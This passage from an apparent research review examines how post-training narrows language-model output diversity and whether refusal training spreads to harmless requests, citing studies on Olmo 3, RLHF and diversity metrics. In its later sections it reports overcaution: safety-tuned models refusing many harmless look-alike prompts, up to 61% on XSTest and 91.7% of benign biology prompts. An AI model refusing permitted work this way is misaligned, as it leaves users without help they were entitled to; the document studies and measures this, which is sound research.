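Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, directly tested whether these metrics measure variety of meaning. They asked crowd workers to write five responses to a prompt, with content as varied as possible. The workers then chose one response and rephrased it five times, keeping the content the same. A metric that measures variety of meaning should score the first kind of set higher. The table shows the rank correlation between each metric's scores and the kind of set.

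| Metric | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completions of three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human raters | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

The metrics ranked differently when Tevet and Berant varied a language model's temperature instead. Distinct-n correlated with temperature at 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for the human raters. They concluded that temperature changes the form of a text more than its content. Checking a diversity metric by raising the temperature, as some researchers do, therefore favors metrics that count words.

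Human raters can mistake low quality for low diversity. In pilot tests, people gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor quality, so Tevet and Berant asked raters to judge quality separately and then ignore it when rating diversity. This bias may lead a safety evaluator to see a loss of diversity when the model has only become less fluent, whereas automatic metrics can give gibberish high diversity scores.

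Newer embedding models may do better than those of 2020. But most are still trained on human writing, and in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) question whether such models remain reliable on the incoherent output of weak language models. In their programming tests, a Llama base model looked the most diverse by embedding distance even though very few of its programs worked.

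### Sample size and decoding settings

Any metric that divides the number of different answers by the number of samples falls as the sample grows. If a model's answers have five equally likely meanings, five samples contain about 3.4 of them on average, a ratio of 0.67. Fifty samples almost certainly contain all five, but the ratio is then 0.10. When sample sizes vary, Shypula and colleagues recommend using the share of answer pairs that differ in meaning, which has an expected value of 0.8 for this model at any sample size. Raw cluster counts rise with more samples, as does the highest possible Vendi score.

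Decoding settings also affect each metric by a different amount. Karouzos and colleagues sampled one base model at a temperature of 1.0 and again at 0.6, with a somewhat different cutoff for improbable tokens. At the lower temperature, EAD was 18% lower on average, mean embedding distance 11% lower, the Vendi score 10% lower and the contradiction measure 3% lower. On one summarization task, though, embedding distance rose by 10%. An evaluator who tests the original model at one temperature and the modified model at another could mistake such changes for an effect of the intervention.

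Answer length is harder to control. Across the 15 tasks that Karouzos and colleagues used, average length did not predict embedding distance. Answers to grade-school math problems and to questions about common misconceptions were about equally long, yet the misconception answers were twice as diverse. Length could still affect the distance within a task, when an intervention replaces long answers with short ones. Cutting all answers to the same length and recomputing the metric would test for this.

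### Within one prompt and across prompts

An evaluator can compute any of these metrics within prompts, by scoring the answers to each prompt and averaging, or across prompts, by pooling the answers to different prompts and scoring the pool. For entropy, the two have an exact relationship:

H(answer) = H(answer | prompt) + I(prompt; answer).

The left side is the diversity of the pool, and H(answer | prompt) is the average diversity within a prompt. The last term, mutual information, measures how much the answer depends on the prompt.

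If a model gives one fixed answer to each of ten equally frequent prompts, and all ten answers are different, the entropy within each prompt is zero but the entropy of the pooled answers is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. If the model gives the same refusal to all ten, both are zero. Mode collapse can therefore leave diversity across prompts largely intact, whereas blanket refusal eliminates it. Reporting only the pooled entropy would hide a collapse within prompts, and reporting only the average entropy within prompts would make the two failures look the same.

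### Leaving out the wrong answers

Evaluators compare diversity over all answers, Dₐ, with diversity over only the correct answers, D꜀, to separate lost errors from real narrowing. Diversity here is the share of answer pairs that differ. Suppose a model answers a math problem 16 times. Eight answers are correct and use the same method, and eight are wrong in eight different ways, so Dₐ is 92/120, or 0.77, and D꜀ is 0. After training, all 16 answers are correct and use that method. Dₐ has fallen to 0 but D꜀ has not changed, so the whole drop came from removing errors. If the original correct answers had been split evenly between two methods, D꜀ would have fallen from 0.57 to 0, which is real narrowing.

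Filtering for correct answers creates two problems when comparing models. The original model often has fewer correct answers than the trained one, which distorts any metric that depends on the number of samples. D꜀ also needs at least two correct answers per prompt, so hard prompts drop out of one model's average but not the other's. Using the same prompts and an equal number of correct answers from each model avoids both problems.

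Shypula and colleagues combine quality and variety in a single number called effective semantic diversity. In its simplest form, it is the number of different valid answers divided by the number of samples. They sampled 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended programming tasks. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something, and two programs count as the same answer if all their outputs match. For stories, an AI judge rated quality and similarity, and each pair's score was its dissimilarity multiplied by the quality of both stories.

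Weighting dissimilarity by quality reversed the ranking of models. When Llama 3.1 8B Base wrote stories from a prompt without examples, the judge gave pairs of its stories an average dissimilarity of 70 out of 100, compared with 25 for Tülu 3 8B, a version with full post-training. After weighting, the base model scored 9.9 and Tülu 19.0. But a version with only supervised fine-tuning scored 19.8, so the later stages of training had added quality without raising the quality-weighted diversity score.

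On the programming tasks, preference-trained models had higher effective diversity than models with supervised fine-tuning alone, by 0.77 standard deviations, but their valid programs were 1.31 standard deviations less diverse. Their effective diversity was higher because they produced enough additional valid programs to outweigh the repetition. Effective diversity is a good measure of what a user gains from sampling repeatedly, but a poor way to test whether an intervention made a model's acceptable answers less varied, because an improvement in quality can offset the lost variety.

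Another weakness of the pairwise formula for programs is that it counts a working program and a broken one as different. If a sample has 16 copies of one working program and 16 broken ones, 256 of the 496 pairs differ, and the score is 0.52. If training repairs the broken programs and all 32 become copies of the working one, the score drops to zero, even though the model has lost nothing useful. Restricting the comparison to valid programs removes this problem.

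*NoveltyBench* combines diversity and quality in its own score, called utility. It rates each answer's quality from 1 to 10, gives repeats no credit, and gives later answers less weight because a user may have stopped asking. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model tested, had the most clusters, 6.74 out of ten, but a utility of only 2.81. Gemma 2 2B had fewer clusters, 5.66, and the highest utility, 4.63. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) plots diversity against quality instead of combining them. On one set of prompts, Llama 3 8B averaged 8.13 clusters in ten samples with a quality rating of 1.28, while its post-trained version averaged 2.58 clusters with a rating of 7.62. A safety evaluator should also keep the two measures separate, because a fall in diversity alone suggests collapse, but if quality falls too, that suggests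 damage.

### Sameness in the structure of a text

Two stories can have different characters, settings and vocabulary and still follow the same pattern. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, looks at two such patterns, the emotional arc of a story and the type of opening it uses. Variety in both collapsed after post-training, even when the training method was designed to preserve diversity. Researchers had judged those methods by word and embedding metrics, which respond mainly to wording and subject matter. The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that the training signal contains unstated preferences for certain patterns, which training exploits and amplifies.

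A claim that an intervention left diversity intact applies only to the features that the chosen metric responds to. For example, a model might keep its range of topics but give every answer the same cautious ending, which a metric that responds only to topic would miss. Evaluators can test for a suspected pattern like this by classifying how each answer ends and calculating the entropy of the labels.

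### Choosing metrics to test for specificity

Semantic entropy among usable answers comes closest to what an evaluator needs for this purpose, provided the evaluator also reports the share of usable answers. Mean embedding distance and the Vendi score take less compute at scale, but they often use the same similarity scores, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. EAD is useful for detecting repeated stock phrases and looping text, but it should not be used alone, because in the Olmo 3 models it often rose while diversity of meaning fell.

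Even a perfect diversity score cannot show that a model still gives the same answers. A model that used to recommend California and Texas equally often and now recommends Ohio and Iowa equally often has the same entropy as before. Sorting the old and new answers into a common set of clusters and comparing each cluster's share would reveal the change. Comparing two batches from the original model shows how much the shares vary by chance.

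A perfect removal would change nothing on harmless prompts. The harmless prompts used to measure diversity need to allow many good answers, because answers to a question with one correct answer vary little to begin with. Side effects tend to be strongest on prompts close to the target. Computing diversity on those prompts both with and without refusals shows whether the model now refuses more often or gives fewer kinds of answers when it complies.

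On the target prompts, the baseline is the original model's answers with the harmful ones removed. If the modified model's answers vary less than this baseline, the intervention has also narrowed the acceptable responses. If the developer wants one standard refusal on these prompts, only the other two groups of prompts can show whether the narrowing stopped at the target.

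## What happens to diversity at each stage of training

After post-training, a model may give fewer harmful answers but also less varied answers to harmless prompts. Safety training may not be the cause of the lost variety, because ordinary post-training also narrows a model's answers. Researchers who tracked several open models through each stage of post-training found that diversity usually drops most during supervised fine-tuning. The size of that drop depends on the training data and on how earlier stages changed the model.

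### An early report that blamed RLHF

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) describes odd behavior in text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. The model gave nearly the same reply every time it was asked "Are bugs real?", saying that there is no one answer, even at a temperature of 1. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97. An older GPT-3 base model, davinci, spread its answers fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

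These patterns were hard to disrupt. When janus edited an answer partway through and let the model continue, the text usually returned to its standard ending. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the answers still followed the template at first, but soon turned into nonsense.

The post originally blamed RLHF in both its title and text. Several sources later told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. According to a reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on highly rated samples. The reply also reports that the fixation on 97 was gone in text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. Across four prompts for random numbers, the entropy of the base model, davinci, was not consistently higher than that of the tuned models. Davinci also reproduced one of janus's signs of collapse, a story in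 which the narrator keeps leaving. A character left in six of its ten completions, though these were sampled at a low temperature.

Commenters on the reply pointed out that davinci was the wrong model to compare with. OpenAI had built both tuned models on code-davinci-002, so the differences janus saw could have come from the fine-tuning or from the change of base model. Another commenter objected that the reply measured only the entropy of the next token. A model could vary its words throughout a story and still end every story with a wedding party. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* later separated these two kinds of diversity in a controlled setup and found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect them differently.

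The exchange gives good reason to think that strong collapse can occur without RLHF. It is poor evidence on whether RLHF makes collapse worse, because it covers only a handful of prompts and OpenAI had barely described how it trained the models.

### What a survey of finished models can show

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", repeating each prompt eight times per model. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity". In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the responses.

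Some of this agreement is normal, since people have favorite examples too. In 20 categories with comparable human data, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first responses. Among people, 31% answered oak. The human data came from US undergraduates around 2004, and a broader group would probably have varied more.

Exact matching of single words avoids a dispute over embedding-based measures of similarity. As Parikh recounts, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied answers to 26,000 open-ended queries and found that models repeated themselves and resembled one another even more. Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) then reexamined the embedding scores behind that finding. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers scored above the similarity threshold, although part of the effect survived.

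A survey like this cannot identify what made the answers so similar, because size, release date and amount of post-training tend to vary together across the 105 models. Providers' settings also matter, and 47 of the 105 services ignored a request for a temperature of 0. When Parikh turned off reasoning in 25 models that allow it, 22 of them gave less conventional answers.

A model's answers can also lack diversity without matching those of other models. Claude Fable 5 named gouda all eight times it was asked for a cheese, while the usual answer was cheddar.

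Two DeepSeek models with a common base come closer to a controlled comparison. V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while the later model, V3.2, did so in only seven. Training after the base model must account for most of that gap. But V3.2 went through both continued training and a new reinforcement learning recipe, so we can't tell from this pair which of them mattered.

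### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues ran the first thorough controlled comparison. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, to summarize Reddit posts, then trained a copy further with RLHF. Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much less diverse in wording and meaning, but the measure of logical disagreement showed no meaningful difference.

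They repeated the experiment with OPT, an older family of models, in five sizes. RLHF cut the mean embedding distance between summaries of the same post from 0.45 to 0.06 in the largest model, which has 6.7 billion parameters. The distance between summaries of different posts was 0.73 with or without RLHF. The model still wrote a different summary for each post, but its summaries of any one post were nearly the same. In the smaller OPT models and in LLaMA, diversity across posts did fall, but by much less than diversity among summaries of the same post.

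A third condition helps explain the drop in variety across posts under RLHF. Kirk and colleagues had the supervised model write 16 summaries for each post, then used the same reward model as RLHF to choose the best one, without training the language model further. The chosen summaries were at least about as varied across posts as ordinary supervised ones, in both wording and meaning. So the reward model's preferences alone could not explain the drop.

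Kirk and colleagues also tried to restore diversity by increasing the KL penalty for moving away from the supervised model. When they raised its weight from 0.01 to as much as 1.0, the summaries became less diverse and generally worse, although the formula for the ideal solution predicts the opposite. Developers therefore cannot count on a stronger penalty to preserve diversity.

The experiment has two limits. Early tests on general instruction following showed no meaningful difference in diversity between the two kinds of model, but Kirk and colleagues suspected that their metrics worked poorly on long answers. The comparison also started from the supervised model, so it could not show how much diversity supervised fine-tuning had already removed.

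### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues could measure that earlier loss in Olmo 3, because they had the base model as well as the intermediate versions. They tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, math, fiction and questions about contested values. Each model gave 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. Apart from the base model, the versions belong to three lineages:

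- **Think** models learn to reason in writing before they answer. Supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards followed.
- **Instruct** models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their 2.2 million supervised examples came from a wider range of sources and contained no written reasoning.
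- **RL-Zero** models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table gives the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
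| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

For the Instruct row, supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model that had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. This round of fine-tuning reduced the loss to 38%, so it increased diversity. Karouzos and colleagues think the broader data were responsible, but they acknowledge that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own. The two datasets also differ in format and content, as well as in the number of sources. The experiment shows that a second round of supervised fine-tuning can undo part of a collapse, but it doesn't show which feature of the data was responsible.

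The effects of DPO and reinforcement learning on diversity depended heavily on the earlier training stages, so it is misleading to describe either method as having a single effect. DPO lowered diversity by 23 points in Instruct, which still had diversity to lose, but by only 4 in Think. Reinforcement learning used the same method in both lineages, yet diversity rose slightly in one and fell slightly in the other.

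RL-Zero's 93% suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce a model's diversity much, but the RL-Zero models also improved less. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K math problems on a single try, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, but preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

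Comparing models at equal accuracy helps show whether they differ in diversity only because they differ in ability. With its written reasoning suppressed, Think solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, the same as the RL-Zero model trained on math, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse. The RL-Zero model also gained more from majority voting, which takes the most common of the 16 answers (15%, compared with 7% for Think). Some of the narrowing in Think must therefore have a cause other than higher accuracy, although Think was not built to answer without its reasoning.

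On the fiction prompts, EAD, a word-based measure of diversity, rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Across all tasks, the Vendi score, which measures the effective number of distinct answers, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

On the instruction-following test, most of the lost diversity was real narrowing rather than the removal of errors. In math, 57% to 64% of the drop remained when only correct answers were counted, compared with less than 10% on HumanEval, one of the sets of programming problems. Questions about contested values have no answer key, so the drop in diversity on them can't be split this way. On PRISM, a collection of such questions, the Think lineage lost 78% of the base model's diversity, one of the largest drops in the study.

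### Whether fine-tuning creates the narrowness or reveals it

Base models often continue a question without answering it, so part of the apparent loss of diversity during supervised fine-tuning comes from the model learning to answer.

Parikh ran the one-word prompts on three series of open models at each stage of training. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the average entropy of the answers in a category fell from 3.19 bits in the base model to 1.35 after supervised fine-tuning. That is like going from about nine equally common answers to two or three. DPO and reinforcement learning then lowered the entropy only slightly, to 1.15 and 1.09 bits. The share of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 surveyed models rose from 23% to 54% with supervised fine-tuning and changed little after that.

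Parikh then read probabilities from the models instead of sampling answers, to separate preference from the ability to answer. The comparison covered about six of the most popular survey answers in each category. The base models already gave the most popular answer the highest probability in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In the 32B model, the figure was 68% both before and after supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning mostly left the favorite in place and concentrated more probability on it.

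Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested the same idea by controlling a model's fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which used the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They then sampled 100 metaphors for each topic. For every topic except hope, one image was clearly the most common, even though fine-tuning had shown the model only the format.

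Next, they added one new training example for each topic. When the example used the image that was already most common, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. An image that had ranked sixth reached only 1% to 12%. The model did not pick up food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, and still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

Supervised fine-tuning can introduce convergence, although Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only reveal and amplify what is already there. In their own follow-up, the model learned the sandwich metaphor when the training data repeated it five to seven times. Real training sets contain millions of examples, and a stock refusal may appear in them far more often than that.

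The word "serendipity" is another counterexample. The Olmo 3.1 32B base model never produced it in 199 answers to "Pick a word". After supervised fine-tuning, it was the most common answer, at 14%. Its share then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Only 395 of the 2.15 million supervised examples contain the word, and Parikh does not claim to know whether they caused the change.

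Fine-tuning probably both strengthens answers the model already favors and installs new favorites, but strengthening existing ones is much easier. The more useful result for a safety evaluator is that a small dataset can bring out a strong favorite on an unrelated topic. A small safety dataset could do the same on harmless prompts, simply by teaching a base model how to answer.

### Whether the missing answers can still be prompted

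Sampling a neutral prompt shows what a model does by default, but not whether it can still give other answers when a user requests them. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, measured the two separately. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each reflecting one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. For each of six values, they trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward one side at a time. They held back all questions about work and family to see whether the effects spread to new topics.

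With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the held-out questions. At first they could still choose the other side when the prompt told them to follow the opposing principle. As training went on, they increasingly chose the trained side regardless of the instruction. DPO and RLHF had the same effect, and it was stronger when the penalty for departing from the starting model was weaker. Theory predicts this relationship, but the summarization experiment by Kirk and colleagues did not show it.

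Dierking and colleagues then checked whether the models could no longer tell which option matched the principle, or could still tell but did not choose it. They showed a model a principle and asked which option expressed it. Accuracy on this test fell about as fast as the models' ability to follow the instruction, and most of their failures to follow it were on questions where they also failed to recognize the matching option.

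The loss was easy to reverse. The researchers took final Llama checkpoints that scored near zero on both tests and trained them briefly on recognition questions alone. Both scores rose above 90%, while the default answers stayed largely unchanged. The recognition and instruction prompts have similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between nearly identical tasks. Even so, the fast recovery suggests that the earlier training had made the distinction hard to use without erasing it.

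The multiple-choice test also made the loss look larger than it was at first. Some versions of the models no longer picked the untrained option but could still write arguments for it. With further training, that ability declined too.

Counting default answers would have given almost the same result for an early version of the model that could still argue either side and a late version that couldn't. An evaluator can tell the two versions apart by explicitly asking for the missing answers. If the model can't produce them on harmless topics, that is an unwanted side effect of the intervention. A model that still produces the target behavior when asked has had its default changed, but the developer hasn't removed the behavior.

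### When a model is too diverse

Less diversity than before is not always too little, because the earlier model may have been more varied than anyone wanted. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures models against a target distribution, such as the answers people give to a survey. Its measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers are the same:

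C(p) = Σ p(y)².

If 70% of people hold one opinion and 10% hold each of three others, the probability that two random people agree (the collision probability) is 0.52. A model that always gives the majority opinion has a collision probability of 1, or 1.9 times the human value. A model that picks evenly among the four opinions has a collision probability of 0.25, or 0.48 times the human value, and is too diverse.

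Supervised fine-tuning can miss the target in either direction. Suppose a developer repeats the training many times, each time with a new sample of data, and gets a different model distribution q each time. Let b(y) be the average of q(y) minus the target p(y). Then

average C(q) − C(p) = variance of q + Σ b(y)² + 2 Σ p(y)b(y),

where the variance is summed over all answers. The first two terms are never negative, so random variation and systematic error both push the average model toward too little diversity. The last term is negative when training leaves too little probability on common answers, and it can outweigh the others. In the example, the model that picks evenly has no variance, a squared error of 0.27 and a last term of −0.54. The total is −0.27, exactly the difference between 0.25 and 0.52.

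The researchers trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages to see which terms dominated. Models that started from random weights were too diverse when the training set was smallest and too concentrated at most larger sizes. Among existing chat models tested on programming problems, two Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, while two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. The researchers then fine-tuned all four, which moved them closer to the human level.

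On three opinion surveys, three of the same four models started with collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times the human value. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four were within 10% of it. The fourth model, the smallest Qwen, started close to the human value but became much less diverse after a little fine-tuning. On one survey, its collision probability rose to 2.2 times the human value before more data brought it back down. So fine-tuning on a small dataset can make a model's output less diverse even when the answers in the dataset are varied, which is a concern for developers who fine-tune on a few hundred safety examples.

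The gap between the model's collision probability, C(q), and the target's, C(p), has to close with enough data. The researchers prove that the gap is at most the square root of KL(p‖q), the divergence of the target from the model, so a divergence of 0.01 nats puts the two probabilities within 0.1 of each other. But a closer fit helps only if the training data have the variety that the developer wants. If the data contain the same stock refusal for every harmful request, a model that fits them better will give less varied responses.

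### The same pipeline without the safety data

Comparing whole models before and after training mixes the effects of safety training with those of everything else that changed. A better baseline is a second model trained from the same checkpoint with the same pipeline, but without the safety data. This is a specificity control, which checks whether an intervention changed anything besides its target. The invented results below show how much the choice of baseline can change the conclusion.

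| Model | Harmful answers | Effective number of answers to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 10% | 6.0 |
| After the full pipeline | 1% | 2.4 |
| After the same pipeline without safety data | 4% | 2.5 |

The pipeline without safety data (last row) produced most of the drop in both harmful answers and diversity. Adding the safety data lowered the harmful rate from 4% to 1% and the effective number of answers only from 2.5 to 2.4. Comparing only the first two rows therefore overstates the effect of safety training, because it attributes to that training the full nine-percentage-point drop in harmful answers and the full 60% loss of diversity. If the last row had shown 5.5 effective answers, the safety data would have been responsible for most of the loss of diversity.

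Deleting the safety examples also shortens training, and the survey experiments suggest that the amount of fine-tuning can itself change diversity. The developer can instead replace the safety examples with the same number of ordinary examples of similar length. The replacements will have their own effects, so it is safest to train one control with them and another without.

Both versions need the same earlier training stages, because the same kind of reinforcement learning had opposite effects on the Think and Instruct models. Testing both versions right after the stage that adds the safety data, and again at the end of training, would show whether later training hides or reverses the effect. Repeating each version's training a few times would show how much diversity varies by chance.

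The control measures the effect of the safety data, given the rest of the pipeline. Distinguishing targeted removal from over-refusal still requires tests on nearby harmless requests. Karouzos and colleagues compared datasets that differed in many ways at once, so they did not isolate the effect of the safety examples. Outside researchers could isolate it with Olmo 3, because its developers publish the training data as well as the models. For a closed model, only the developer can run the comparison.

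## Whether refusal training changes only the answers to harmful requests

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Because this goal is easy to state, refusal training is a good test of whether a change affects only the behavior developers target. It often affects other behavior too. Several safety-tuned models refuse many harmless requests that look harmful, and some training methods also lower scores in math and science.

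### How uniform refusals are

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared the first five words of two safety-trained models' answers to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The most common opening began about 1% of answers to harmless prompts and over 20% of answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful prompts began "I cannot provide information". Self-BLEU, which measures word overlap between answers, was also higher for harmful prompts.

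Refusals are also predictable word by word. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Instincts* that, in four models under attack, average next-token entropy was lower in safe refusals than in harmful answers (0.48 compared with 1.16 in Llama 3.1 8B). This makes general collapse harder to rule out, because sharpening a model's distribution over whole answers favors refusals, which are more uniform.

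Zhang and colleagues call this pattern an outlier mode, meaning a response that is improbable under the original model and nearly independent of the prompt. But both models in their count had already been through safety training, and the count doesn't include results for the same 2,000 prompts on each model before that training. It therefore can't show how much of the uniformity came from safety training, or whether answers to harmless prompts were more varied before it.

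They also ran a controlled experiment on how models learn refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on a mixture of harmless and harmful instructions and varied only the response to the harmful ones. That response was a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, or a safe response written for that request. Within about 100 training steps, the model reproduced either fixed text almost perfectly, even on harmful prompts it had not seen. It never matched the tailored responses nearly as closely.

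So a model can learn to refuse harmful-looking requests in much the same way as it learns to answer them with an arbitrary string. Part of the contrast comes from the measurement, since exact overlap favors a target that never changes. The learning curves also cover only harmful prompts, so they don't show whether the fixed text also appeared in answers to harmless ones.

Fixed refusals also wore off faster. After a further 10,000 harmless training examples, the harmful-answer rate rose from 42% to 80% for the model with fixed refusals and from 35% to 61% for the model with tailored responses. Both methods had suppressed much of the behavior without removing it.

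Uniform wording was a poor predictor of over-refusal. On a test of harmless but sensitive prompts, the model with fixed refusals refused 9.2% and the model with tailored responses refused 9.6%. These results don't suggest that training for varied refusals improves targeting, though developers have other reasons to do it.

### The same harmful prompts before and after training

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) supply part of the missing comparison by giving the same harmful prompts to twelve versions of Olmo 3, starting with the base model. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, 39.0% of the base model's answers were unsafe. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 3.0% in the Instruct lineage, which answers directly, and to 8.9% in the Think lineage, which reasons first. DPO then raised the rate in both lineages, and the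 finished models ended at 3.9% for Instruct and 7.6% for Think.

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity in the same family of models, and greater diversity loss did not correspond to greater safety. After supervised fine-tuning, Think had lost more diversity than Instruct but was less safe. DPO then reduced Instruct's diversity further, while its unsafe rate rose. If general diversity loss were the main cause of the safety gains, we would expect the opposite in both cases. Two lineages with different training data can't settle the question, but they are evidence against diversity loss as the whole explanation.

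### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Counting unsafe answers doesn't measure over-refusal, so evaluators also use harmless prompts that share words or topics with harmful ones. *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 such prompts, written by hand, with 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings, as in a question about how to kill a Python process. *XSTest* also contains 200 clearly unsafe prompts, such as a question about killing a person, which were made by slightly editing the safe ones.

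The test includes unsafe prompts because a model that complies with everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. They also show whether a model responds to a sentence's meaning or just to a word like "kill".

*OR-Bench* (2024) uses an automated pipeline to generate prompts for a much larger test. It counts a refusal as over-refusal when a safe and plausible answer exists. Its examples range from "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" to a shop owner's question about common shoplifting methods. Developers could reasonably disagree about some borderline prompts, so a high over-refusal rate may partly reflect a stricter policy.

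The score is usually the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, which depends on what counts as a refusal. Searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" is easy but misses polite explanations that never answer the question. Zhang and colleagues instead had GPT-4o sort responses into refusals and attempts to comply, and told it to count deflections as refusals. But with only two labels, a broken model's garbled text may be counted as an attempt to comply. A third label for unusable answers avoids this. Latif and colleagues take a similar precaution with harmful prompts by not counting a missing answer as a successful refusal.

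### How far refusals spread

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested two safety-tuned versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. When the harmful request was stated plainly, the original model responded safely 72% of the time, and both tuned versions, SafePATH and STAR-1, did so 100% of the time. On harmless XSTest prompts, the refusal rate rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePATH and to 36.4% with STAR-1.

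Either version would have looked like a complete success if judged only on the harmful requests. The 100% score slightly overstates that success, because a judge rated each response from 1 to 5 and only a 5, for fully carrying out the harmful request, counted as unsafe.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar spread across more methods. The original model refused 3% of XSTest's harmless prompts, STAR-1 refused 30%, and another tuned model, RealSafe-R1, refused 61%. SafeChain refused none of them, but its average safety score was only 59%, compared with 52% for the original.

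Sun and colleagues' own method initially had a false-refusal rate of 42%. When they added harmless requests that resembled harmful ones to the training data and rewarded helpful answers to them, the rate fell to 10% and the average safety score fell from 99% to 96%. Most of the over-refusal was therefore avoidable with a small reduction in safety.

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. As training went on, the models refused more harmful prompts and also more harmless prompts that resembled them. By the end, the two larger models refused more than 90% of the harmful prompts and more than 20% of the harmless ones.

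A training step that makes refusal more likely on a prompt x also changes the probability of refusal on another prompt x′, roughly in proportion to a similarity K(x′, x). K measures how much the answers to the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. It was high between harmful prompts and safe prompts that resemble them, and it stayed high throughout training. Lu and colleagues therefore added an earlier training stage that pushes the model's internal representations of the two groups apart, and over-refusal fell. They used the 250 safe XSTest prompts in that stage, so their results on other benchmarks are better evidence that it works than their XSTest results.

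Refusals seem to spread much less to ordinary requests. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, an open-weight model, answers relatively few harmless requests on safety-related topics. But it refused only 2.3% of 100,000 ordinary user prompts, compared with 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B, another open-weight model. Some of those prompts may have been harmful, so the 2.3% may include appropriate refusals.

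A capable model can still refuse almost everything on sensitive subjects. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign biology research prompts 91.7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7% of the time. These figures come from only 12 prompts with five trials each, and a test of finished models can't show how much of the refusal comes from training.

### Whether safety tuning lowers reasoning scores

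In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report the largest losses. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but its average accuracy on three math and science benchmarks also fell, from 63.4% to 32.5%. That is below the 40.8% the underlying model scored before any reasoning training. When they instead used SafeChain, a dataset that puts long written reasoning before each refusal, accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but 30.8% of the answers to harmful questions were still harmful.

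Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But every refusal in the most damaging dataset follows the same short piece of reasoning, so the model may have learned to cut its reasoning short on all questions. Training a copy of the model on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short reasoning would test this explanation.

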